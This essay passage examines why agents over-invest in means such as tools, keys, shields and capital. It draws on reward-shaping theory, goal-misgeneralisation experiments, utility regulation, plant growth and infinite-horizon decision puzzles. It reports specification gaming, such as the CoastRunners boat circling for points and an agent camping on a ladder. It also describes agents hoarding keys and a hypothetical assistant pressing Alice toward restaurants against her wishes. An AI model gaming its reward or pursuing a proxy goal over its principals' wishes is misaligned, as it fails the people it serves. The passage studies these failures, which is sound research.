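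These cases are thought experiments. The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The argument is therefore better at explaining how a small error can have a large effect than at predicting how often this will happen.

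### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

Similar failures are much older than this analysis. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

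Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple version with four positions in a row. Each move between positions costs 1, and the last move, from the fourth position to the goal, earns 100. Going straight to the goal from the first position therefore earns 97. If the designer adds 3 for every move between positions towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If it can do this without limit, it should never go to the goal.

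OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. Instead of finishing the race, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% higher than human players. The reward for intermediate steps was already part of the game's scoring, not a hint added by OpenAI, which had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

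In both cases, people had written the reward function by hand. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) instead used learned rewards in nine Atari games. The program learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long and from recordings of an expert player. While it played, it regularly received new comparisons and updated its reward model. To test the learned rewards, the researchers took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents did much worse than the originals. The predicted reward rose sharply while the actual game score collapsed.

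In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues examined a video of one of these agents playing the game and report that the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and that the agent then stayed at the top permanently. This fits both of their properties, since the agent can be at the top of the ladder any number of times but can finish the level only once.

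The ladder is good evidence of what happens when a reward function rewards a means, but weaker evidence that people's expectations cause it to do so. In most of the experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, regardless of what might happen after the clip ended. The reward models in this test seem to have come from such runs. Ibarz and colleagues blame the imprecise timing of the learned rewards, which matched the true score better over long periods than over short ones. A reward that arrives slightly too early can have the same effect as a reward for the step before.

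Their experiments with human judges support the other part of the argument better. They told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still favoured behaviour that they thought would lead somewhere. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This trapped agents in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where they repeated fruitless behaviour. Each game had only one run with human judges, and errors in the judges' labels explain some of the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

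Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model. With continuing feedback, judges could mark the useless behaviour down as soon as it became common. But this works only if the judges recognise that the behaviour is useless. They can easily tell that a character on a ladder is getting nowhere, but may find it much harder to tell whether a company's research programme is making progress.

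### Paying for progress instead of position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward useful steps without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which can be any guess about how promising the state is. Whenever the agent goes from a state *s* to a state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

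*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

This is safe because the potentials of intermediate states cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that goes from A to B to C receives Φ(B) − Φ(A) and then Φ(C) − Φ(B), which add up to Φ(C) − Φ(A). The extra reward therefore depends only on where the agent starts and ends, and going in a circle earns nothing. With discounting, the agent gets γΦ(B) for arriving at B and loses Φ(B) one step later, when rewards count for γ times as much, so the two still cancel. If the agent carries on indefinitely, the extra reward totals −Φ(A), where A is its starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change the ranking of policies.

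Klassen applies the formula to the row of four positions, giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9 as well. A move forward earns 2, as it did with the faulty bonus, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it would without any extra reward. Every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 more than before, so going straight there earns 106 instead of 97.

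The same method would repair the workshop, even with potentials equal to the values that caused the problem. A conflated proxy rewards the agent for being in a promising state, but this method rewards it for entering one and penalises it for leaving. The agent would receive 18.6 for starting to make tools and another 1.2 for moving on to fill the order, then lose 19.8 when it returned to waiting. A second day of toolmaking would bring no extra reward, leaving only the correct penalty of 1.

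These potentials would also make the problem very easy, because an agent that looked only one day ahead would choose correctly. In every state, the best action would have an immediate expected reward of 0.186, while turning orders away would earn 0 and extra toolmaking −1. In practice, the designer does not know the true values, since finding them amounts to solving the problem, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Their potentials rose with each flag collected.

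Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended their result by giving the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* may give the clearest explanation of why the method works. Many learning programs start with an estimate of how good each action is and revise it with experience. Wiewiora proved that adding the potentials to these initial estimates leads to the same revisions throughout learning as giving the extra rewards. The designer's opinion about which means are useful therefore acts as a starting belief that experience can correct, whereas a conflated proxy makes that opinion part of the goal, which experience can't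 change.

The method's practical benefits may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only slightly more than ordinary bonuses did, although its results depended much less on the size of the rewards. The method also requires the designer to know which rewards are hints. If a program has learned a single reward function from people's choices, the designer can't simply take out the part that reflects value.

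People may instead judge an action by how it compares with the best one available, which could avoid this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues, who studied rewards based on this comparison. A reward that measured it exactly would preserve the best policies. In experiments, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it.

### Companies that profit from capital

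Economists know a similar problem from the regulation of monopolies. Many governments have let electricity companies and other utilities charge enough to earn a fixed percentage on their capital, such as power stations and cables. In 1962, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that if this percentage is higher than what the capital costs the company, the company will use too much capital. This is now called the Averch–Johnson effect.

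Suppose a company pays 8% a year for its capital. It can serve its customers most cheaply with $100 million of capital, which costs $8 million a year, and $8 million a year of labour. If the regulator allows a 10% return on capital, the company can charge $18 million and make a profit of $2 million after paying for its capital. If it doubles its capital to $200 million, its labour costs fall to $4 million, but its capital costs rise to $16 million. The service now costs $20 million instead of $16 million, yet the company can charge $24 million and make a profit of $4 million.

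The additional capital saves $4 million of labour but costs $8 million. If customers would pay at most $24 million for the service, an unregulated monopoly would charge them that amount, keep its capital at $100 million and make $8 million. In this simple case, the regulation halves the company's profit without reducing what customers pay, because the other half covers the net cost of the extra capital. The effect disappears if the allowed return is exactly 8%, since extra capital then brings no extra profit.

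The regulator wants a cheap and reliable service, and capital is only a means to it. The rule makes the company's profit depend on the amount of capital, just as the faulty proxy makes the agent's reward depend on time spent making tools. But the company has to keep serving its customers to earn anything, so it over-invests only up to a point, whereas the workshop abandons its orders completely. Rewarding the means therefore does less damage when the agent must also produce the end to collect the reward.

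### Whose standard the agent violates

The designers considered climbing the ladder and hitting targets to be means, but the reward functions reward these actions without reference to any further goal. The agent on the ladder and the boat in the lagoon can therefore behave as they do without confusing means with ends. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. It adds that finding such a loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how good the algorithm is.

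In the workshop, an ideal maximiser of the faulty proxy would make tools for ever. Toolmaking is now part of its goal, so it would not be investing too much in a means. The impossibility claim still holds, because the maximiser over-invests only by its designer's standard.

The diagnosis claim covers this agent too, since it includes misspecified agents, but here the diagnosis is no criticism of the agent's reasoning. Better reasoning could even make things worse. A careless agent that sometimes got distracted and filled an order would serve the workshop's owner better than a perfect one. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution the designer did not intend, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Omohundro's prediction that agents become more rational as they gain resources therefore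 shouldn't reassure a designer unless the reward is right, and even agents trained on a correct reward sometimes hoard.

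## Trained agents that keep collecting tools

The workshop's faulty reward and the boat race's scoring both gave credit for the means. An agent can also over-invest when its reward depends only on the end, because training adjusts the agent's behaviour until it earns a lot of reward in the situations it meets, but does not copy the reward function into the agent. If two habits earn the same reward in all of those situations, training does not favour the better one, and the agent may acquire the one that fails elsewhere.

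*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training. One agent learned a video game in which it had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

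The boat in the lagoon scored higher than human players on the reward it was trained on. But an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on its own training reward, so the designer cannot solve the problem by correcting the reward function.

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training that is varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with reward in training but not afterwards. They think that most realistic tasks meet both conditions. They suggest that an agent is more likely to learn the substitute if that goal is simpler than the true one or comes up more often. The means to a goal often have both advantages. An agent that needs a tool to earn a reward always gets the tool first, and recognising a tool is easier than working out whether another one would be useful.

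### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues tested this with a game called Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

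Suppose a training level has 3 keys and 10 chests. Each key opens a chest that would otherwise stay shut, so its marginal return is one chest, minus the effort of fetching the key. An agent that takes every key and an agent that takes only the keys it can use both take three. If a test level has 10 keys and 3 chests, the marginal return is one chest for each of the first three keys and nothing for the other seven. The two agents should now behave differently, but neither has been in a level where extra keys were useless, so training has not taught either of them when to stop.

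The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Its average reward was also much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, but this drop alone is weak evidence of hoarding, because an agent that got lost would also earn less. The agent's route through the maze is better evidence, though Langosco and colleagues describe it without counting the surplus keys.

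Training also gave the agent little reason to hurry, because the discount factor of 0.999 reduced a reward's value by only 0.1% for each step of delay. A 30-step detour to fetch useless keys would make each chest opened afterwards worth about 3% less. With such light discounting, hoarding would greatly reduce the agent's total reward only if it ran out of time and left chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues compare the agent with humans, who evolved under selection for having descendants but tend to care more about things like food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when trained on a substitute for it. Pursuing keys may therefore be a good shortcut for a limited learner as long as keys are scarce. The diagnosis claim lists bounded agents and learned agents as separate possibilities,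 but an agent that hoards keys could be both.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Keys and Chests, the researchers made the tools abundant. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the agent made its tools useless by using them successfully.

The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it cannot simply outrun them. The agent does best to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

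Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had rarely seen a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes.

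The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random. Training episodes half as long as the test episodes were therefore enough, provided they included the period after the monsters were gone.

The 25-step agents did not ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them, and place these agents somewhere in the middle. They also point out that the agents had some relevant evidence in training, because they received a reward for every apple they ate and none for picking up shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in the first 25 steps, so training did little to distinguish the two goals.

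Another experiment by Shah and colleagues produced the opposite mistake. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every tree it chops down in a small grid that holds up to ten. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing, so the standing trees are a form of capacity. By their formula, the chance of a new tree appearing is about 29% when nine are standing, about 9% when one is, and one in a million when none are. The agent should therefore spare trees when few remain.

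This agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. By the time it was skilled enough to destroy the whole forest, it had learned to chop even the last few trees, and it usually did. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In other runs, where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent never recovered.

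Goal misgeneralisation therefore has no built-in bias towards over-investment. The agents collected too many shields because more shields had nearly always been better during training, and the agent in the forest left too few trees because more chopping had always been better. Predicting which mistake an agent will make requires knowing what was scarce while it was learning.

### Choosing levels that expose the fault

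If an agent hoards because it has never seen a surplus, the obvious remedy is to train it on situations that have one. This is harder when designers do not know which situations to include. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how often an agent has to see such situations and whether a training program could find them automatically.

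Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests uses a 13-by-13 maze. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A level ends when the agent has opened every chest it can, or after 128 steps. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and added runs with no revealing levels and runs with only revealing levels. They tested the agents on revealing levels, and on ordinary levels to check that the agents had learned to play the game.

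With ordinary training, in which a program picks levels at random, the agents misgeneralised unless about 10% of the levels were revealing. This is because a rare mistake barely affects the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a hoarder scores 0.4 less than the best possible agent on revealing levels and equally well on the others. If 1% of training levels are revealing, hoarding reduces its average score by only 0.004. If the agent's average stops improving once it is within 0.01 of the best possible, the hoarding may remain. An agent that still hoards and later meets only revealing levels will score 0.4 less than the best possible agent.

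Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose training accepts any agent whose score is within a certain margin of the best possible. If the proportion of revealing levels is no larger than that margin, some agent that pursues the substitute goal will pass. By contrast, an exact maximiser of the training reward would avoid hoarding on levels with surplus keys even if they made up only one in 100,000, because doing so would raise its average reward very slightly. But if no training level had surplus keys, the training reward would not determine how the maximiser should behave when it met some.

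The alternative is to choose levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second program looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In the example, this program would pick only revealing levels, and the hoarder's average loss in training would rise from 0.004 to 0.4. A program that looked for low scores could pick useless mazes in which walls block off all the chests. The agent's regret on those levels is zero, since nobody could do better.

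In theory, an agent that comes within a small margin of minimising its worst-case regret will score within the same margin of the best score on any mixture of these levels it meets later. In practice, the results for Keys and Chests depended on how the program measured regret.

- When it knew the best possible score for each level, the most advanced method was robust to misgeneralisation at every share of revealing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.
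- When it had to estimate the best possible score, the same method did worse than picking levels at random.

The estimate was the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. If an agent has always hoarded and never opened more than one of the three chests, its best score is 1. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the program removes the level from the training set. In this game, agents rarely open many chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the program tended to miss the levels that mattered most.

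Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded the average number of keys the agents carried. An agent can use at most three keys in a level with three chests, so carrying more suggests that it is collecting too many. The average rose and fell with the failures to score, which supports the view that the low-scoring agents were hoarding keys and had not just lost their skills.

Choosing levels by regret can thus cut the share of revealing levels an agent needs from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, but only if the program has the best possible score for each level. To find that score, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a computer check 21,600 sequences per level. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent can pick up the keys in 6 orders, choose and order three of the chests in 720 ways, and interleave keys and chests in 5 ways. Nobody could check every possible sequence of actions for a company deciding how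 many machines to buy. The method also requires a designer who can generate revealing situations and a reward that is correct in them.

### Seeking keys for their own sake

An agent may seek power or resources as a means to something else or for their own sake. An ideal maximiser that values only opening chests collects keys as a means and stops when it has enough. If training has instead made an agent value keys for their own sake, it has no such reason to stop, and a lack of chests would not make the next key less attractive.

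The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in Keys and Chests collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would have a good reason to do this in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where opening the last chest ends the level. But other details of Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation for their agent's behaviour.

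In the original game, a display in the corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is already carrying. The agent sometimes started towards these displayed keys and spent the rest of the level trying to reach them. A learned tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key would explain this better than a goal of using keys or of owning as many as possible, since the agent already had those keys.

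These agents also had no memory. They chose each move from the current screen alone, so they could not have noticed that their last three keys had brought no reward. But memory would not necessarily have helped. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced this partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, and could in principle have worked out that it was going to the wrong places.

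Different parts of an agent may even learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In the coin game, the estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made it possible to walk through the wall, the agent did so all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had learned to go right and the part that estimated reward had learned to value being at the wall, so neither had learned to go for the coin.

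For these reasons, "the agent wants keys" is a convenient summary of the agent's behaviour and may not describe anything inside it. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without requiring the agent to represent a goal or have a desire to pursue it. The diagnosis claim holds whether the agent has learned a habit or an end, because training can produce either. The two would need different remedies, though. Making chests more rewarding might outweigh a moderate liking for keys, but it would do little about a habit of ignoring chests whenever a key was in view.

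### What language models say and what they do

Thorstad argues that these experiments provide little evidence about more capable AI systems. He accepts that a simple agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake. But he thinks that as systems become more capable and learn from a broader range of environments, they misgeneralise less often and less severely, much as humans do. Language models have learned from text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and any current one can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would consider doing this, it answered that "hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive".

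The question was easier than the one the agent faced in the maze. That agent opened some chests but spent too long fetching keys it could not use. A model that avoids the mistake of ignoring chests could still take a fifth key when it needs only three, just as a company that would never stop selling its products could still buy too many machines. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and he is right that no experiment with keys or shields shows anything close to that. But an agent can over-invest in tools without seeking nearly that much power.

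A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do, not do it. People can explain why they should stop buying books and still buy them. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer video calls but keeps booking restaurants, and even tries to persuade her to go. It does this because training gave it a different goal, and knowing what Alice wants does not change that goal.

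Shah and colleagues also found a real case in Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example conversations in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 by asking for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. They also instructed it to give the answer once it had the values of all the variables. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was and gave the answer 8 only after the user had replied.

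Asking a question is a small investment in knowledge, and this one had no possible benefit. The cause resembles that of the other failures, since asking at least one question had been right in every example. The case shows that a model can over-invest in information even when a written instruction implies it should not. It is weak evidence about current models, because Gopher is old and was following a pattern from ten examples, with no further training on the task. It also does not show whether Gopher could have explained its mistake.

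The unnecessary tool calls that Sun and colleagues studied suggest that a model can contain information about whether a tool is useful without acting on it, even if those calls were not mistakes by the models' own standard.

Thorstad's point about breadth of training is much stronger than the evidence from GPT-4o's answer. In the experiments with coins and shields, a wider range of training situations largely or completely solved the problem. A system that has often dealt with both shortages and surpluses has less chance to learn that more is always better. But the results from Keys and Chests add the condition that situations that contradict this lesson must be common enough to affect training. Reading about surpluses may not be a substitute, since a model can learn from text to describe a good decision and later learn from training on tasks to make a different one. Shah and colleagues also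 point out that some features of the world stay the same throughout training, and that designers will find it hard to anticipate which of them will later change.

The experiments do not show how common the problem is either. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, though not the one in which the agent followed its partner. They call for research on how often systems fail when something that stayed fixed during training later changes, and on whether such failures become more or less common as systems grow.

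For language-model agents, a fair test would compare what a model says with what it does over a long task. For example, researchers could ask a model how many machines a simulated business needs, then let it run the business for a simulated year and count how many it buys. They would need to set costs and demand so that the best number can be calculated, and include some businesses where machines are scarce and others where they are plentiful. Profit alone would not show whether the model bought too much, because a business can fail with a full warehouse when the model forgets to send out orders. Similarly, an agent may lose a strategy game or finish a software project late for reasons other than building too much. If a model gave the right number but regularly bought more, its correct answer would be no protection against hoarding. If it bought the right number even in conditions unlike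 those of its training, that would give Thorstad's reply the behavioural evidence that GPT-4o's answer cannot provide.

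## Long horizons and plans with no best stopping point

If a model ran a simulated business for a year, and the business could grow by 2% a day as long as it reinvested everything, the way to maximise the year's total output would be to do nothing but buy machines until November. Most observers would find this alarming, but heavy investment by an agent with plenty of time may not be a sign of a flaw, which is an objection to the diagnosis claim. Unlimited time also raises a problem for the impossibility claim, because there may be no best moment for the agent to stop investing.

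### When to switch from growth to output

Suppose a machine starts with the capacity to make one box of paperclips a day. While it reinvests everything, it makes no boxes and its capacity grows continuously at a rate of 5% a day. Once it switches to production, its capacity stays the same. It has 100 days.

On any day, the machine can switch or wait one more day. If it waits, it loses a day's output but raises its output on every remaining day by about 5%. With 60 days left, it would gain 5% of 60 days' output, or three days' worth, so it should wait. With 10 days left, it would gain only half a day's worth, so it should already have switched. The gain equals the loss when 20 days are left, because 5% of 20 days is one day.

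In general, if capacity grows at rate *r* per day, the best time to switch from building capacity to making boxes is 1/*r* days before the end. A machine that has *T* days and switches *x* days before the end makes *x*·e^(*r*(*T* − *x*)) boxes, and this number is highest when *x* = 1/*r*.

| Day of the switch | Boxes per day afterwards | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 65 | 25.8 | 903 |
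| 80 | 54.6 | 1,092 |
| 95 | 115.6 | 578 |
| 99 | 141.2 | 141 |
| 100 | – | 0 |

Switching 15 days late does much more harm than switching 15 days early. Dividing the machine's capacity between reinvestment and production each day doesn't help either. An even split would make about 224 boxes, and no fixed split would make more than about 277.

A later deadline lengthens preparation but not production. With 1,000 days, the machine should prepare for 980 and produce for 20. With 20 days or fewer, it should start producing at once. No real machine could grow by 5% a day for 980 days, since its capacity would increase by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. If growth slows, the machine should switch to production when the time left equals 1 divided by the current growth rate, which is 100 days at a growth rate of 1% a day.

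Annual plants face the same problem. A plant can use what it produces by photosynthesis to grow more leaves or to make seeds, and it has only one season. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited*, worked out that a plant makes the most seeds if it puts everything into growth until a certain moment and everything into seeds after that. The switch comes 1/(*RL*) before the end of the season, where *R* is the net production per unit of leaf weight and *L* is the leaves' share of the growing plant's weight. If each gram of leaf produces 0.1 grams a day and half of the plant is leaf, the plant grows by 5% a day and should switch 20 days before the end. Cohen's full formula allows for plants that reuse some of their leaves to make seeds. If this plant could reuse a fifth of its leaf weight, it should switch two days later, because leaves grown in those two days would also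 add to the seeds at the end.

When the length of the season varies at random, the best switch from growth to reproduction in Cohen's model is gradual rather than abrupt, and becomes more gradual as the variation increases. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) argues that the prediction of an abrupt switch follows from the assumption that growth and reproduction are independent. But Lindh, Johansson and colleagues (2016) prove that an immediate switch is best in a model that includes limits on growth, such as leaves shading one another.

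For the first 80 of its 100 days, a machine that follows the best plan behaves exactly like one that will never make a box. Heavy investment before the best switching date is therefore no evidence of a flaw. Investment after that date is better evidence, but an observer has to know the growth rate and the deadline to work out the date.

### Saving 97.5% of income

The machine invests either everything or nothing because each box is worth as much to it as the one before. Economists usually assume that extra consumption is worth less to people the more they already consume. Under *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Consuming nothing would be infinitely bad, so an agent with this utility function always consumes something.

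Suppose such an agent lives for ever, earns a return of *r* a year on its wealth and discounts future utility at a rate of δ a year. Its plan is best if it couldn't gain by moving a dollar of consumption from one year to the next. The delayed dollar would grow at rate *r*, but it would lose value at rate δ because of the delay, and lose more as the agent's consumption grew. These effects balance when consumption grows at rate *r* − δ. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, so the agent reinvests that part of its return and consumes the rest, which is a fraction δ of its wealth each year. It therefore saves 1 − δ/*r* of its income.

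With *r* = 4% and δ = 0.1%, an agent with $1 million earns $40,000 a year, consumes $1,000 and saves $39,000, or 97.5% of its income. It could have consumed $40,000 every year from the start, but under its best plan its consumption takes about 95 years to reach that level.

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, used this figure to criticise the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government. According to Dasgupta, the Review set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An η of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. He called the resulting savings rate "patently absurd" and noted that Britain was saving about 15% of its GDP.

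Dasgupta calculated the 97.5% savings rate himself, for a model economy with no uncertainty and an assumed return of 4%. He says the Review proposes spending about 1% of global GDP a year on climate change, so the savings rate is at most an implication of its assumptions. The economist Brad DeLong disputed even that implication in a reply quoted on the website Econlib. He argued that output in Dasgupta's model is very different from reported GDP, and that a society consuming 77.5% of its output would be far from absurd. But he agreed with Dasgupta that the choice of η matters most, and thought the Review should have considered values from 1 to 5.

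Dasgupta had little problem with the low value of δ, but he objected to setting η at 1 because that would have the present generation make itself poor for the sake of much richer people. The savings rate in this simple model is (1 − δ/*r*)/η, so it falls to about 49% if η is 2 and to 19.5% if η is 5. A higher δ also lowers it. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, initially used a δ of 3% and an η of 1, which would give a savings rate of 25%.

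A savings rate can be too high in more than one sense. Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, describes Dasgupta's criticism as normative, meaning that people ought not to save so much, and a similar criticism by Martin Weitzman as descriptive, meaning that people don't in fact save so much. Both critics object to the values in the model, not to how its agent reasons from them. An agent with those values would be right to save 97.5% of its income every year, for ever. The critics are claiming that the model is misspecified, and that claim depends on an independent view of what the values should be.

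### When the time never runs out

As δ approaches zero, the savings rate approaches 100%. At zero, the formula gives exactly 100%, so an agent that followed it would never consume anything. The philosopher John Pollock described a simple case of this kind in a 1983 paper, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. Pollock imagines a bottle of wine that keeps improving for ever and asks when we should drink it. Whichever day we choose, a later one would have been better, but never drinking it is the worst plan.

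A machine with no deadline is in the same position if its capacity grows faster than it discounts the future. Suppose its capacity starts at 1,000 boxes a year and grows by 5% a year until it switches to production, which then continues for ever. If it discounts future boxes by 3% a year, each year of waiting raises the total value of its plan by about 2%. A 3% yearly risk of ruin has the same effect on expected output as the discount, so the table below covers both cases.

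| Year of the switch | Discounted total, or expected total with a risk of ruin | Chance of surviving until then, with a risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 41,000 | 74% |
| 100 | 246,000 | 5% |
| 200 | 1,820,000 | 0.25% |
| Never | 0 | – |

If the discount rate or the risk of ruin were 6%, the machine should switch at once. If the rate were exactly 5%, all switching dates would be equally good. As long as growth stays constant, no rate makes it strictly best to wait for a while and then switch.

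Even small gains from waiting can cause this problem. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that receives nothing until it first takes a certain action. If it does this at step *k*, it receives a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 1/2 at the second step, 9/10 at the tenth, and always less than 1. An agent that lives for a fixed number of steps should wait until the last one, but an agent that lives for ever can always get a larger reward by waiting another step, so it never acts and receives nothing.

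In these examples, any agent that eventually switches has invested too little by its own ex ante standard, because switching later would have been better, and only an agent that never switches has invested too much. The impossibility claim does not apply here because there is no best plan.

### How sensible choices can leave an agent with nothing

The lack of a best plan doesn't explain why an agent would end up with the worst one, but *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) shows how this can happen. In one of its puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so the man accepts. When the day is over, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening, and the man spends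 eternity in Hell.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the man goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. A day in Hell is a good investment only if he eventually collects the reward. The machine that never produces a paperclip makes the same mistake, because it invests today on the assumption that it will start producing later.

An agent can also keep postponing a reward because it looks only a short way ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. The agent always considers only the current step and the next, so it plans to wait one step and take 2/3. After that step, it sees that it could get 3/4 by waiting again, so it changes its plan. It does this at every step and never receives anything.

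This agent is *time-inconsistent*, meaning its plans change even though it learns nothing new. People can be time-inconsistent too. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The same flaw can also lead an agent to invest too little. In an experiment in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent kept collecting a small immediate reward while planning, at every step, to leave for a larger delayed one. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, though Lattimore and Hutter think it seldom causes serious trouble because few games reward waiting in this way.

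The diagnosis claim is right about time-inconsistent agents, whose way of weighing the future makes them over-invest. But removing that flaw does not give the machine without a deadline a best plan. Suppose the machine can predict its own choices perfectly. If it expects to switch tomorrow, it should wait today, because switching tomorrow is better than switching now. If it expects to keep investing forever, it should switch now, because some boxes are better than none. So any policy would have it make the wrong choice on some day.

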